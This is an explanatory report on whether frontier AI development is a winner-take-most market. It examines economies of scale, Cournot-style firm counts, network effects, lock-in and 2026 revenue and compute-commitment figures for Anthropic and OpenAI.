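# Winner-take-most dynamics in AI markets and whether falling behind ruins a developer

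## What would it mean for AI to be a winner-take-most market?

In a winner-take-most market, one or a very few leaders get most of the revenue or profit, though others may survive. In web search, for example, Google answers the great majority of the world's queries, and Microsoft's Bing has survived for years on a small share of the rest. Some AI developers and commentators expect the market for the most capable AI models to end up the same way, or worse. They think a developer that falls behind will lose nearly everything and be unable to win it back.

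The claim is about frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available. Such a company falls behind when its models are clearly less capable than the best rival's for long enough that customers notice, not just for a month.

At the end of 2026, the strongest models on sale come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division began as Elon Musk's xAI, also train large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic filed to do so in October. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

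### Early statements of the claim

The idea was circulating within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* quoted an internal email, which became public in April 2023, from the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace. He wrote that when the industry turns to a new technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and added that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

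Anthropic made the best-known forecast that same month, in fundraising documents seen by the news site TechCrunch. TechCrunch reported that the company sought as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI, and told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The forecast is narrower than its reputation suggests. Anthropic wrote of "companies", which leaves room for several winners, and did not say in that sentence what a company outside the group would be worth. "Anyone" is also ambiguous. Some readers have taken it to include OpenAI, and others to mean only newcomers such as the French start-up Mistral. On the second reading, the forecast is about how hard it is to enter the market and doesn't address whether an established rival would be ruined. It also comes from a pitch deck, which is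 a sales document, and investors have a reason to invest now if they think they will soon lose the chance.

Schillace and Anthropic also described different mechanisms. In Schillace's version, the winner is whoever arrives first, while in Anthropic's it is whoever has the best model at a certain date. OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot, but according to Parekh, Anthropic, once the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke, had become the Coke by 2026, "for now". If Parekh is right, this is evidence against Schillace's version but not against Anthropic's.

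In a leaked memo of May 2023, a senior Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real barrier to keep rivals out. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, disagreed about the most capable models, which they saw as tending towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than two could. Behind the frontier, they expected a crowded market in which lagging developers compete intensely on price. The paper therefore supports the winner-take-most claim only at the frontier.

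The newest version of the argument concerns future AI systems that build their successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its planned share sale. In Mowshowitz's summary, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which help still more. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The statement deserves somewhat less weight because it is Mowshowitz's paraphrase and because companies use prospectuses to warn investors of nearly everything that might go wrong.

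### How a frontier developer earns and spends money

The first large expense is training. A developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters on huge amounts of text and other data until it performs well. The developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's 2024 summary of work by Korinek and Vipra, put the initial training of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with many projections reaching a billion within a few years. These costs don't depend on how many customers the model attracts.

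The next cost is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer uses some chip time, so this cost rises with use. Vipra and Korinek called it low in 2023. It matters more now because reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The LessWrong essay *capital and industry* cites that extra work as a reason access to capital matters so much while chips are scarce.

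AI developers sell two main products. Individuals and offices buy subscriptions, usually for a flat monthly fee. Businesses that want to build a model into their own software buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and pay by the amount of text that goes in and out. Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use and subscriptions, with none from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Nearly half of it came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Those three companies also invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and compete with it.

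Compute, the industry's word for computing capacity, is the largest cost. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. According to Rijo, compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Rapid revenue growth brought that share down, and it would rise just as quickly if the growth reversed. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay as they go, with no further commitment, while its obligations to suppliers run for years. Tully counts $630 billion in seven such supplier contracts, about 70% of it payable even if Anthropic leaves the machines idle. A developer in that position could lose its customers long before it could cut its costs, and this risk accounts for much of the fear of falling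 behind.

### Five terms from economics

Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output grows, because a large fixed cost is spread over more sales. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it prints a thousand copies or a million. Write F for the fixed cost, c for the cost of serving one more customer and q for the number of customers, and the average cost per customer is

F/q + c.

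Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a generation of models and $50 a year on serving each customer. The leader has 100 million customers, so its average cost is $100 + $50 = $150. The follower has 10 million, so its average cost is $1,000 + $50 = $1,050. At a price of $200, the leader makes $5 billion and the follower loses $8.5 billion. This result assumes that both have the same fixed cost. If the follower can reach the same quality later for $1 billion, its average cost falls to $150, matching the leader's. AI developers also incur the fixed cost again with every generation of models, whereas a railway can use the same track for decades.

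A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful as more of a person's friends join. INET judges this effect weaker for AI models than for social media, and gives more weight to the data feedback loop, in which more use yields data that improve the product, which attracts more use. A messaging app's users benefit directly from being able to reach each other, whereas a chatbot's users benefit from one another only if the developer can use their conversations to improve the model.

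A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or accumulated context by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to move a salary and standing payments to a new bank. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI suppliers that compete with their own customers, gives the example of a business that has built a product around one model's features. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) identifies another source. If the rival supplier is short of chips, taking on one more client becomes very expensive for it, however willing the client is to move.

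Multi-homing means using several suppliers of the same kind of product at once, as when a passenger keeps two ride-hailing apps and orders whichever car is nearer. Companies can do this with AI models through routing software, which sits between their own programs and the developers' APIs and sends each request to a model of their choice. *The Inference Bottleneck* says such software may lower switching costs over time.

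A market tips when a small lead grows by itself until one firm holds most of the market. In the 1980s, households bought VHS video recorders because shops stocked more VHS tapes, and shops stocked more VHS tapes because households had the recorders. The competing Betamax format died out. A market can also tip towards the worse product. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, gives the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and warns that chance events could shape AI markets in the same way. It also argues that rapid technical progress prevents any one developer's dominance from becoming stable. Economies of scale alone do not tip a market. Something must also draw customers to the leader and keep them there, which is hard when customers use several suppliers at once.

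### The claim as a chain of premises

Hardly anyone has set the argument out in full. Put together from its various statements, it runs as follows.

1. Leads grow by themselves. A developer that is ahead today will be further ahead in the next generation of models.
2. Customers follow the best model, so the laggard's revenue drains to the leader.
3. Laggards cannot fund a return, because they can neither earn nor raise the money for the next round of training.
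4. The loser's remaining value is near zero.

The first premise has a present form and a future form. In the present form, a developer with more customers gets more data and more money for compute. In the future form, which INET calls "intelligence feedback loops", the leader uses its AI to build the next AI and so pulls away from everyone else. Market data from 2026 can test the present form but provide little evidence about the future form, which is mostly what forecasters have in mind when they expect a permanent lead.

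The second premise is about the market today and can in principle be checked against sales figures. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper that argues for combining many specialised models, suggests one reason it might hold: users gravitate to a single interface that does everything, so they may never find a model that is better in its niche. But a customer who moves to the best model this year can move again next year. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist whom Fried quotes, lists the lack of guaranteed customer loyalty among the arguments against a very high value for Anthropic, one of the market's leaders.

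The argument works only if customers leave a developer that falls behind and then stay with the leader, and these requirements are in tension. If switching is easy, the leader keeps its customers only as long as it has the best model, and a follower that catches up can win them back. If switching is hard, a follower keeps many of its customers even with a weaker product. Both requirements hold only if followers never catch up in capability, so the argument depends almost entirely on its first premise.

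The third premise is also about the present, but it depends on what investors expect to happen later. Competition can push prices down to the cost of serving customers, c in the formula above, which leaves nothing to pay for training. INET reported in October 2024 that, by some accounts, the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. Besiroglu (2026) made a similar point in June, that staying ahead typically takes more spending on compute than existing models bring in. If so, both leaders and laggards depend on outside money, and the premise holds only if investors desert just the laggards. The premise applies much less to Google, which can pay for training out of its advertising business, than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

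The fourth premise is mostly about future AI. In any market like today's, a company with paying customers, trained researchers and contracts for scarce chips is worth something. Its value falls close to zero only if the winner's systems can do everything the loser's can, far better and at a price the loser cannot match, or if the loser's debts exceed the value of its assets.

The argument is fragile because it needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be about 41%. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises, though. The second and third alone would be enough to drive a follower out of frontier training, whatever the company was worth afterwards.

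### Four ways to lose

"Losing everything" can refer to a company's revenue, to its place at the frontier or to its existence as an independent firm. A developer can lose one of these and keep the others.

| Outcome for the follower | Still earns revenue? | Still at the frontier? | Still independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower profit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survival behind the frontier | Yes, often less | No | Yes |
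| Absorption by another firm | Through its new owner | Possibly | No |
| Closure | No | No | No |

Lower profit is normal for the second-best firm in an industry. Survival behind the frontier means that a developer stops trying to build the best model and sells something cheaper or more specialised, in the crowded part of the market where Vipra and Korinek expected thin margins. Absorption is the hardest to classify. Shareholders may profit from a sale, and the research may continue, as it did after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google's AI unit still trains frontier models under that name. But a sale could be a complete defeat for founders who started the company to control how AI develops. Closure is the only one of the four outcomes in which the developer loses everything.

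The claim that falling behind ruins a developer usually refers to a near-existential loss, which is worse than lower profit but short of closure. A loss is near-existential if the follower's value (V_F) is a small fraction of the leader's (V_L) and the follower has no realistic way to undo the loss. A ratio V_F/V_L below a tenth could count as small, though any cut-off is a matter of judgement.

The ratio alone proves little. Tully reports an expected value for Anthropic of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. A rival worth $100 billion would be at about 5% of that and easily meet the first condition, yet it would still be one of the larger companies in the world. It could even reach that ratio without losing any value, because the leader grew faster. The second condition matters more, because being at 5% is a temporary setback if the company can recover within two generations of models. If it can't, it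 has lost the race for good, even if it stays in business.

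## How many frontier developers can the market pay for?

The simplest argument for expecting only a few winners in AI is economies of scale. Customers' spending has to cover the fixed costs of every developer that stays in the race. If each developer's fixed cost is large compared with what customers spend in total, the market can pay for only a handful of developers, or perhaps only one.

### What developers pay before the first customer arrives

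*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three parts. The largest fixed cost is pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of data. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use such as customer service, is a much smaller fixed cost. Only the cost of inference, which is running the model for users, rises with use. One pre-trained model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer with many products spreads the cost of pre-training over all of them, which economists call an economy of scope.

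The paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. It also cites a finding that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. If that growth had continued, a comparable training run in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

Such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs researchers use to find a design that works. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of models it released. The fixed cost F is therefore closer to a large laboratory's annual budget than to the price of one training run.

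Data and talent add to F, and both favour companies that are already large. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's text-collecting software, according to a count that Korinek and Vipra cite. Google and Meta, unlike start-ups, can train on material from their own platforms. Developers can partly get around the shortage by generating training data with models, but then they pay for compute instead. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Higher pay does little at first to increase the number of such researchers, because the expertise takes years to acquire.

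### Serving customers is not cheap

Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that inference costs are substantial, though lower than the fixed costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Tully reported $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. This expense was about 71% of revenue in the first quarter and 48% in the second.

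That fall reflects economies of scale. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by about $2.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 33 cents of extra compute spending. Some of that extra spending probably went into training. If Anthropic didn't cut its training budget between the quarters, 33 cents is a rough ceiling on the compute cost of serving another dollar of revenue.

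Anthropic swung to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended filing that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The cost of serving one more customer therefore rises when a developer sells more than it planned for, which slows any tipping of the market while chips remain scarce.

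### Why were prices so low?

Korinek and Vipra found close competition among developers in November 2024, although costs like these would be expected to let large developers pull away from small ones. Their first draft, from September 2023, had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which users choose between two models' answers. The scores implied that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time, and to Anthropic's, in fourth place, about 58%. By many accounts, prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

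Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which firms sell identical products and undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In theory, such a market can support only one firm, because a second would drive the price down to the cost of running the model, and neither could pay to develop its next one.

Low prices in 2024 could have meant that too many developers had entered and that most would later have to leave, so they weren't evidence that economies of scale were weak. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors put up with such losses because each hopes to own a survivor.

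By 2026 prices were no longer so close to cost, at least at Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue was about twice its compute bill, including training. Developers still competed on price, though. Bloomberg reported that aggressive price cuts were among the reasons OpenAI's growth recovered in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

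### Counting the firms

How many developers can survive depends on how hard they compete on price. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described a case between Bertrand's price war and a monopoly. In his model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where customers will buy all of it.

Cournot's model suits AI fairly well, because developers reserve chips long before they know what customers will pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that with too little capacity Anthropic could lose customers to competitors, and with too much it might not earn enough to pay for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can reach the same result as in Cournot's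 model.

Suppose that customers spend a fixed total S each year, that N identical firms serve them, and that each unit of output costs c to serve. If the firms together sell Q units, the price is P = S/Q. A firm that sells one more unit gains the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. It stops expanding when the net gain equals the cost of serving:

P(1 − 1/N) = c.

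The margin on each unit, P − c, is therefore P/N, so a firm keeps one Nth of its revenue after serving costs. Its revenue is S/N. Before paying its fixed cost, it earns

S/N × 1/N = S/N².

New firms enter as long as this covers F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives the number of firms that the market can support:

N = √(S/F).

If customers spend $200 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $20 billion, N is √10, or about 3.2, so the market can support three firms. Each takes in $66.7 billion and spends $44.4 billion on serving, which leaves $22.2 billion to cover the fixed cost and a $2.2 billion profit. If a fourth firm entered, each would have only $12.5 billion left to cover the fixed cost and would lose $7.5 billion a year.

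Because of the square root, the number of firms rises more slowly than spending. For the market to support six firms instead of three, customers would have to spend $720 billion. If F grows as fast as S, the number of firms doesn't rise. The serving cost c drops out of the formula because customers end up paying it, so expensive inference doesn't by itself reduce the number of firms, as long as it is equally expensive for all of them.

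Korinek and Vipra's paper describes the same opposing effects without the formula. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but better models enlarge the market. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

### Developers choose their own fixed costs

The calculation so far takes the fixed cost, F, as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that firms in many industries choose their own fixed costs. He compared food and drink industries in six countries. One company's salt is much like another's, so a salt producer gains little by spending heavily to make its product stand out, and a larger country can support more producers. A soft-drink company can win customers by advertising, and it advertises more when there are more customers to win. Its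 fixed cost therefore rises with the size of the market, so a few firms can keep large shares however big the market becomes.

Frontier developers are much more like soft-drink companies, with research in place of advertising. A better model attracts customers, and the more customers spend, the more it is worth spending on research to have the better model. Korinek and Vipra add that developers can plan such spending with some confidence because of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it.

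Adding quality to Cournot's model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that customers will pay twice as much for a model that is twice as good, and that the cost of developing a model of quality u is proportional to u^β. If β is 3, doubling the quality multiplies the development bill by eight. A firm that makes its model 1% better than its rivals' adds roughly 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ to its earnings and 1% of βF to its development bill. Firms keep improving their models until the two are equal. Combining that condition with F = S/N² gives

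N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

S no longer appears, so in this version the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market. If β is 3, N is about 3.2, and there is room for three developers whether customers spend $200 billion or $2 trillion. Each would spend about a tenth of S on development, or about $20 billion in the smaller market and $200 billion in the larger one.

The market can support more firms when β is higher. When every improvement is very expensive, outspending a rival is poor value, so developers stop spending sooner and their fixed costs stay lower relative to sales. At a β of 5, the market can support four firms. It can support at least two unless β is below 1, meaning that a model worth twice as much to customers costs less than twice as much to develop.

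Scaling laws suggest that such a low value is unlikely, since each further gain in performance typically takes several times as much compute. But β is hard to measure because it depends on what customers will pay rather than how a model scores on tests. A small gain in reliability could be worth a lot if it lets a company give a model a whole job instead of half of one.

### What the two largest independent developers earn and owe

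Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Apart from the expensive short-term compute, the main cause of the loss was a $2.0 billion charge, not paid in cash that quarter, for a donation-matching programme.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Dina puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic, by its own adjusted measure, had a profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Adjusted figures leave out certain costs, and the two companies may not leave out the same ones.

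| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $1.0 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Operating result, third quarter | $0.6 billion loss; about $2.5 billion profit (adjusted) | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Long-term commitments, mostly compute | $900.9 billion | $730 to $750 billion (outside counts) |

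The revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller than $7 billion a quarter. But this difference can't explain why one company roughly breaks even and the other spends twice what it earns.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion because they come from different dates and count different things. In early September, Parekh compared $517 billion for Anthropic with $750 billion for OpenAI. Tully's $630 billion covers seven infrastructure contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI, based on a tracker of signed contracts for computing power. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total at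 roughly $800 billion after reading the October prospectus.

Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion in its November 2 amendment and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. The later figure, which is the best one to use, includes leases as well as purchases, and most of it is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

The total is less alarming when spread over time, but still very large. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's bill. The average bill through 2030 is about $106 billion a year. Williams (2026) therefore concludes, in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, that Anthropic's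 annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

OpenAI's plans are on the same scale. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company raised its projected spending on compute by more than 40% between February and July. This is a forecast, so it isn't comparable with the contracts in the table, but it fits Sutton's account of firms that raise their own fixed costs as they come to expect a larger market.

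### Few developers, but which ones?

These figures allow a rough estimate of N. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion at an annual rate. Neither company's fixed cost is public, and the commitments can't be used to estimate it because they also include the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic's total operating costs were $10.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $42 billion a year, so its fixed cost must have been lower than that.

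With S at $108 billion, N is 1.6 if the fixed cost F is $40 billion, 2.3 if it is $20 billion and 3.3 if it is $10 billion. F is uncertain by a factor of four, so the market might support anywhere from one to three developers. On 2026 revenue alone, the market for frontier models looks very small and might not support two companies that spend as much as OpenAI does.

The estimate is probably too low. It leaves out what customers pay Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. It also compares this year's research spending with this year's sales, although developers do the research to earn next year's sales. The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while training costs have historically grown about threefold a year. If both rates held for another year, S/F would rise and the market could support more firms. But they may not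 hold, because Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, and research budgets may now be growing faster than threefold a year.

Some developers also don't need AI customers to pay for their models. Google can use the same model in search, email and office software, and it designs its own chips. Meta released its Llama models for free, which Korinek and Vipra attribute partly to its advertising income. Companies like these can stay at the frontier even when √(S/F) is too low to leave room for them. This puts a developer with no other business at a disadvantage, because a rival with outside income can take its customers without having to recover F from them.

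A high fixed cost doesn't keep everyone out, either. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked third among developers on the LMSYS leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. Entry has become much more expensive since then, and few people have Musk's access to money. Still, it is hard for one company to monopolize a market that rich newcomers can enter.

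Economies of scale make a market with two to five frontier developers much more plausible than one with twenty. The market would shrink to a single developer only if something else also happened, such as fixed costs growing faster than sales for years, or a price war that no rival had enough outside income to survive.

Economies of scale also don't determine which firms survive. In Cournot's model the firms are identical, so the formula doesn't favor the first entrant or the current largest firm. At the end of 2023, products built on OpenAI's models, including those Microsoft sold, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Anthropic's share was too small to be shown separately in the chart that Korinek and Vipra reproduced. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. For most of that time OpenAI could spread its fixed cost over far more sales,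 but this didn't keep it ahead.

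## Do AI products have network effects and lock-in?

Unlike economies of scale, network effects can draw customers to the largest supplier. Lock-in discourages customers from leaving their current supplier, so strong lock-in can stop any one supplier from taking over a market that several share.

### Do chatbots get better as more people use them?

Chatbots have much weaker direct network effects than messaging apps because most people use them alone. Developers have added group chats and shared projects, which may encourage an office or family to use the same product, but Claude's answers are just as good for someone whose friends all use ChatGPT.

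Americans' behaviour in March 2026 fits the view that chatbots lock users in less than messaging apps, which people rarely abandon because they would lose touch with everyone on them. After OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War and Anthropic turned down a partnership, US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about 200% above their average, and for five days Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT, *State of AI 2026* reports (Huang, 2026). But ChatGPT soon regained its lead in downloads, and some of those who uninstalled it may hardly have used it.

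Advertising could create an indirect network effect, because advertisers prefer a large audience. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. But users don't choose a chatbot for its advertisers, so the extra income helps OpenAI attract users only if OpenAI spends it on better models, which is an economy of scale.

The data feedback loop is a more serious candidate. In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two kinds of learning. Across-user learning uses one customer's data to improve the product for everyone, which works like a network effect. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, which creates a switching cost.

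How long user data protect a leader depends on how soon the product's learning levels off. In an earlier article, Hagiu and Wright contrasted smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's habits in a few days, so a rival's thermostat soon catches up. A driver-assistance system keeps encountering new situations on the road, so more data remain useful for years.

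Chatbots probably have some network effects and some lock-in. Suppose a model's error rate on a subject is 20%/√n, where n is the number of earlier conversations about it, in thousands, and the leader has four times as many conversations as the follower. On a rare subject, with 4,000 conversations against 1,000, their error rates are 10% and 20%. On a common subject, with 400,000 against 100,000, the rates are 1% and 2%, and few customers would switch suppliers over that difference.

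The loop tips a market only if customers also respond strongly enough to the difference in quality. Let r be the ratio of the leader's customers to the follower's. If each doubling of data improves a model by the same amount, and each further step in quality multiplies the customer ratio by the same factor, then the ratio in the next generation is

r^k,

where k combines the gain from data with the customers' response to it. If k is 1.5, a lead of 4 to 1 becomes 8 to 1 and then about 23 to 1. If k is 0.5, the same lead shrinks to 2 to 1 and then 1.4 to 1. The market tips only when k is above 1, and k falls as learning levels off.

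Web-traffic data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that k is below 1 for chatbots. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb estimates, reports that ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits to seven leading chatbots in February 2025 and Claude had 1.4%, a ratio of about 55 to 1. By October 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 5 to 1. Other differences between the products may explain the change, but if so, they outweighed any advantage ChatGPT gained from having far more conversations.

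Everyday chats may also be the wrong data for training models to do the most valuable work. Programmers' corrections improve a coding assistant more than chats about holiday plans do, and many of Anthropic's customers are programmers. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, which limits what they can learn from the companies that use their models most intensively.

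### Applications and connectors

A market can tip toward one platform when outside programmers write for the most popular one and users then choose it for its applications, as households chose VHS for its tapes. OpenAI has tried several times to build such a platform. It launched ChatGPT plugins in 2023 and dropped them about a year later, opened a store for customised chatbots in 2024, and brought other companies' apps into ChatGPT in 2025.

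A shared standard has made it harder to keep such applications exclusive. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to other software and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A connector built for one assistant can now work with another.

The ecosystem could still become a stronger force. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes finished products that use AI models as still "in their infancy, except for a few industries" (quoted in *KI ist anders*). If one of those products becomes indispensable and works only with its owner's models, a shared standard won't help rivals much.

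### How businesses choose between models

An earlier version of that article, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed evidence on business customers. It uses data from two marketplaces for API access. The first, OpenRouter, lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection, and the economists tracked how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model handled during 2025. The second is Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose records show which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft.

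Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's rose just above 40% by midyear. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that it offered free for a time through several programming tools, and soon took the lead. The leading developer usually had between 25% and 50% of the tokens.

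Different models also led in different uses. Google's models ranked first in just over half of twelve categories, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Within a category, usage was often very concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market split equally between two or three firms. Translation scored close to 8,000, roughly equivalent to an 89% to 11% split between two firms. The index for OpenRouter as a whole was much lower. A high score doesn't prove that a category has tipped, since programming changed leaders while staying concentrated.

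OpenRouter probably overstates turnover in the wider market. It makes switching unusually easy, its customers are mostly young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. It was also growing fast. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that daily usage rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A developer could have kept every customer over that period and still fallen from 50% to about 10% of usage. So the changes in leadership are good evidence that new demand is open to anyone, but weaker evidence that existing customers leave.

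In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular on OpenRouter than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was more expensive and scored lower on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% without extended reasoning, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, or that branding and closer integration with coding tools kept customers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* also points to the effort of experimenting. A programmer can select another model in seconds, but checking whether an application still works properly takes much longer.

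In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Yet most of the firms using several models put over 90% of their usage on a single one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than dividing work between models.

One can read these figures equally well as evidence of easy switching or of concentration. A firm that has tested a second model has already done part of the work of moving, so its main supplier can't fall far behind or raise prices much without risking the account. But if a firm spends $1 million a year on models and puts 95% of it into its favourite, the runner-up gets at most $50,000. Spending within each account is then winner-take-most, even if different firms choose different winners. A developer could therefore have thousands of customers who know its models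 well and still earn little from them.

The Azure figures are seriously limited because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that counted as using several models may have used only an older and a newer one from OpenAI, which isn't multi-homing across suppliers. A firm that used OpenAI's models on Azure and bought Claude through Amazon would have appeared to use only OpenAI's. Fradkin found a more even mix in coding applications such as Cline, but each application pools many users, who may each favour a single model. The 2026 article uses only OpenRouter data, so it can't settle whether customers multi-home across suppliers.

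### What a customer loses by leaving

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all remember facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. This is Hagiu and Wright's within-user learning. It gives existing users a reason to stay but new users no reason to prefer the largest supplier, so it can't tip a market on its own.

For many people, a chatbot's memory consists of facts about their job, their family and how they like things written, which they could explain to another chatbot in a few minutes. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let users copy their memories from ChatGPT or Gemini into Claude. A year's worth of projects and files is harder to move, and heavy users have more to move. According to Huang, the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Accumulated context may explain some of the difference, but people also spend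 more time with products they like.

Changing supplier is harder for businesses than for individual users. A company that adopts a model may connect it to customer records, get approval from lawyers and security staff, and rewrite instructions until the model follows them reliably. It has to repeat much of this work if it switches.

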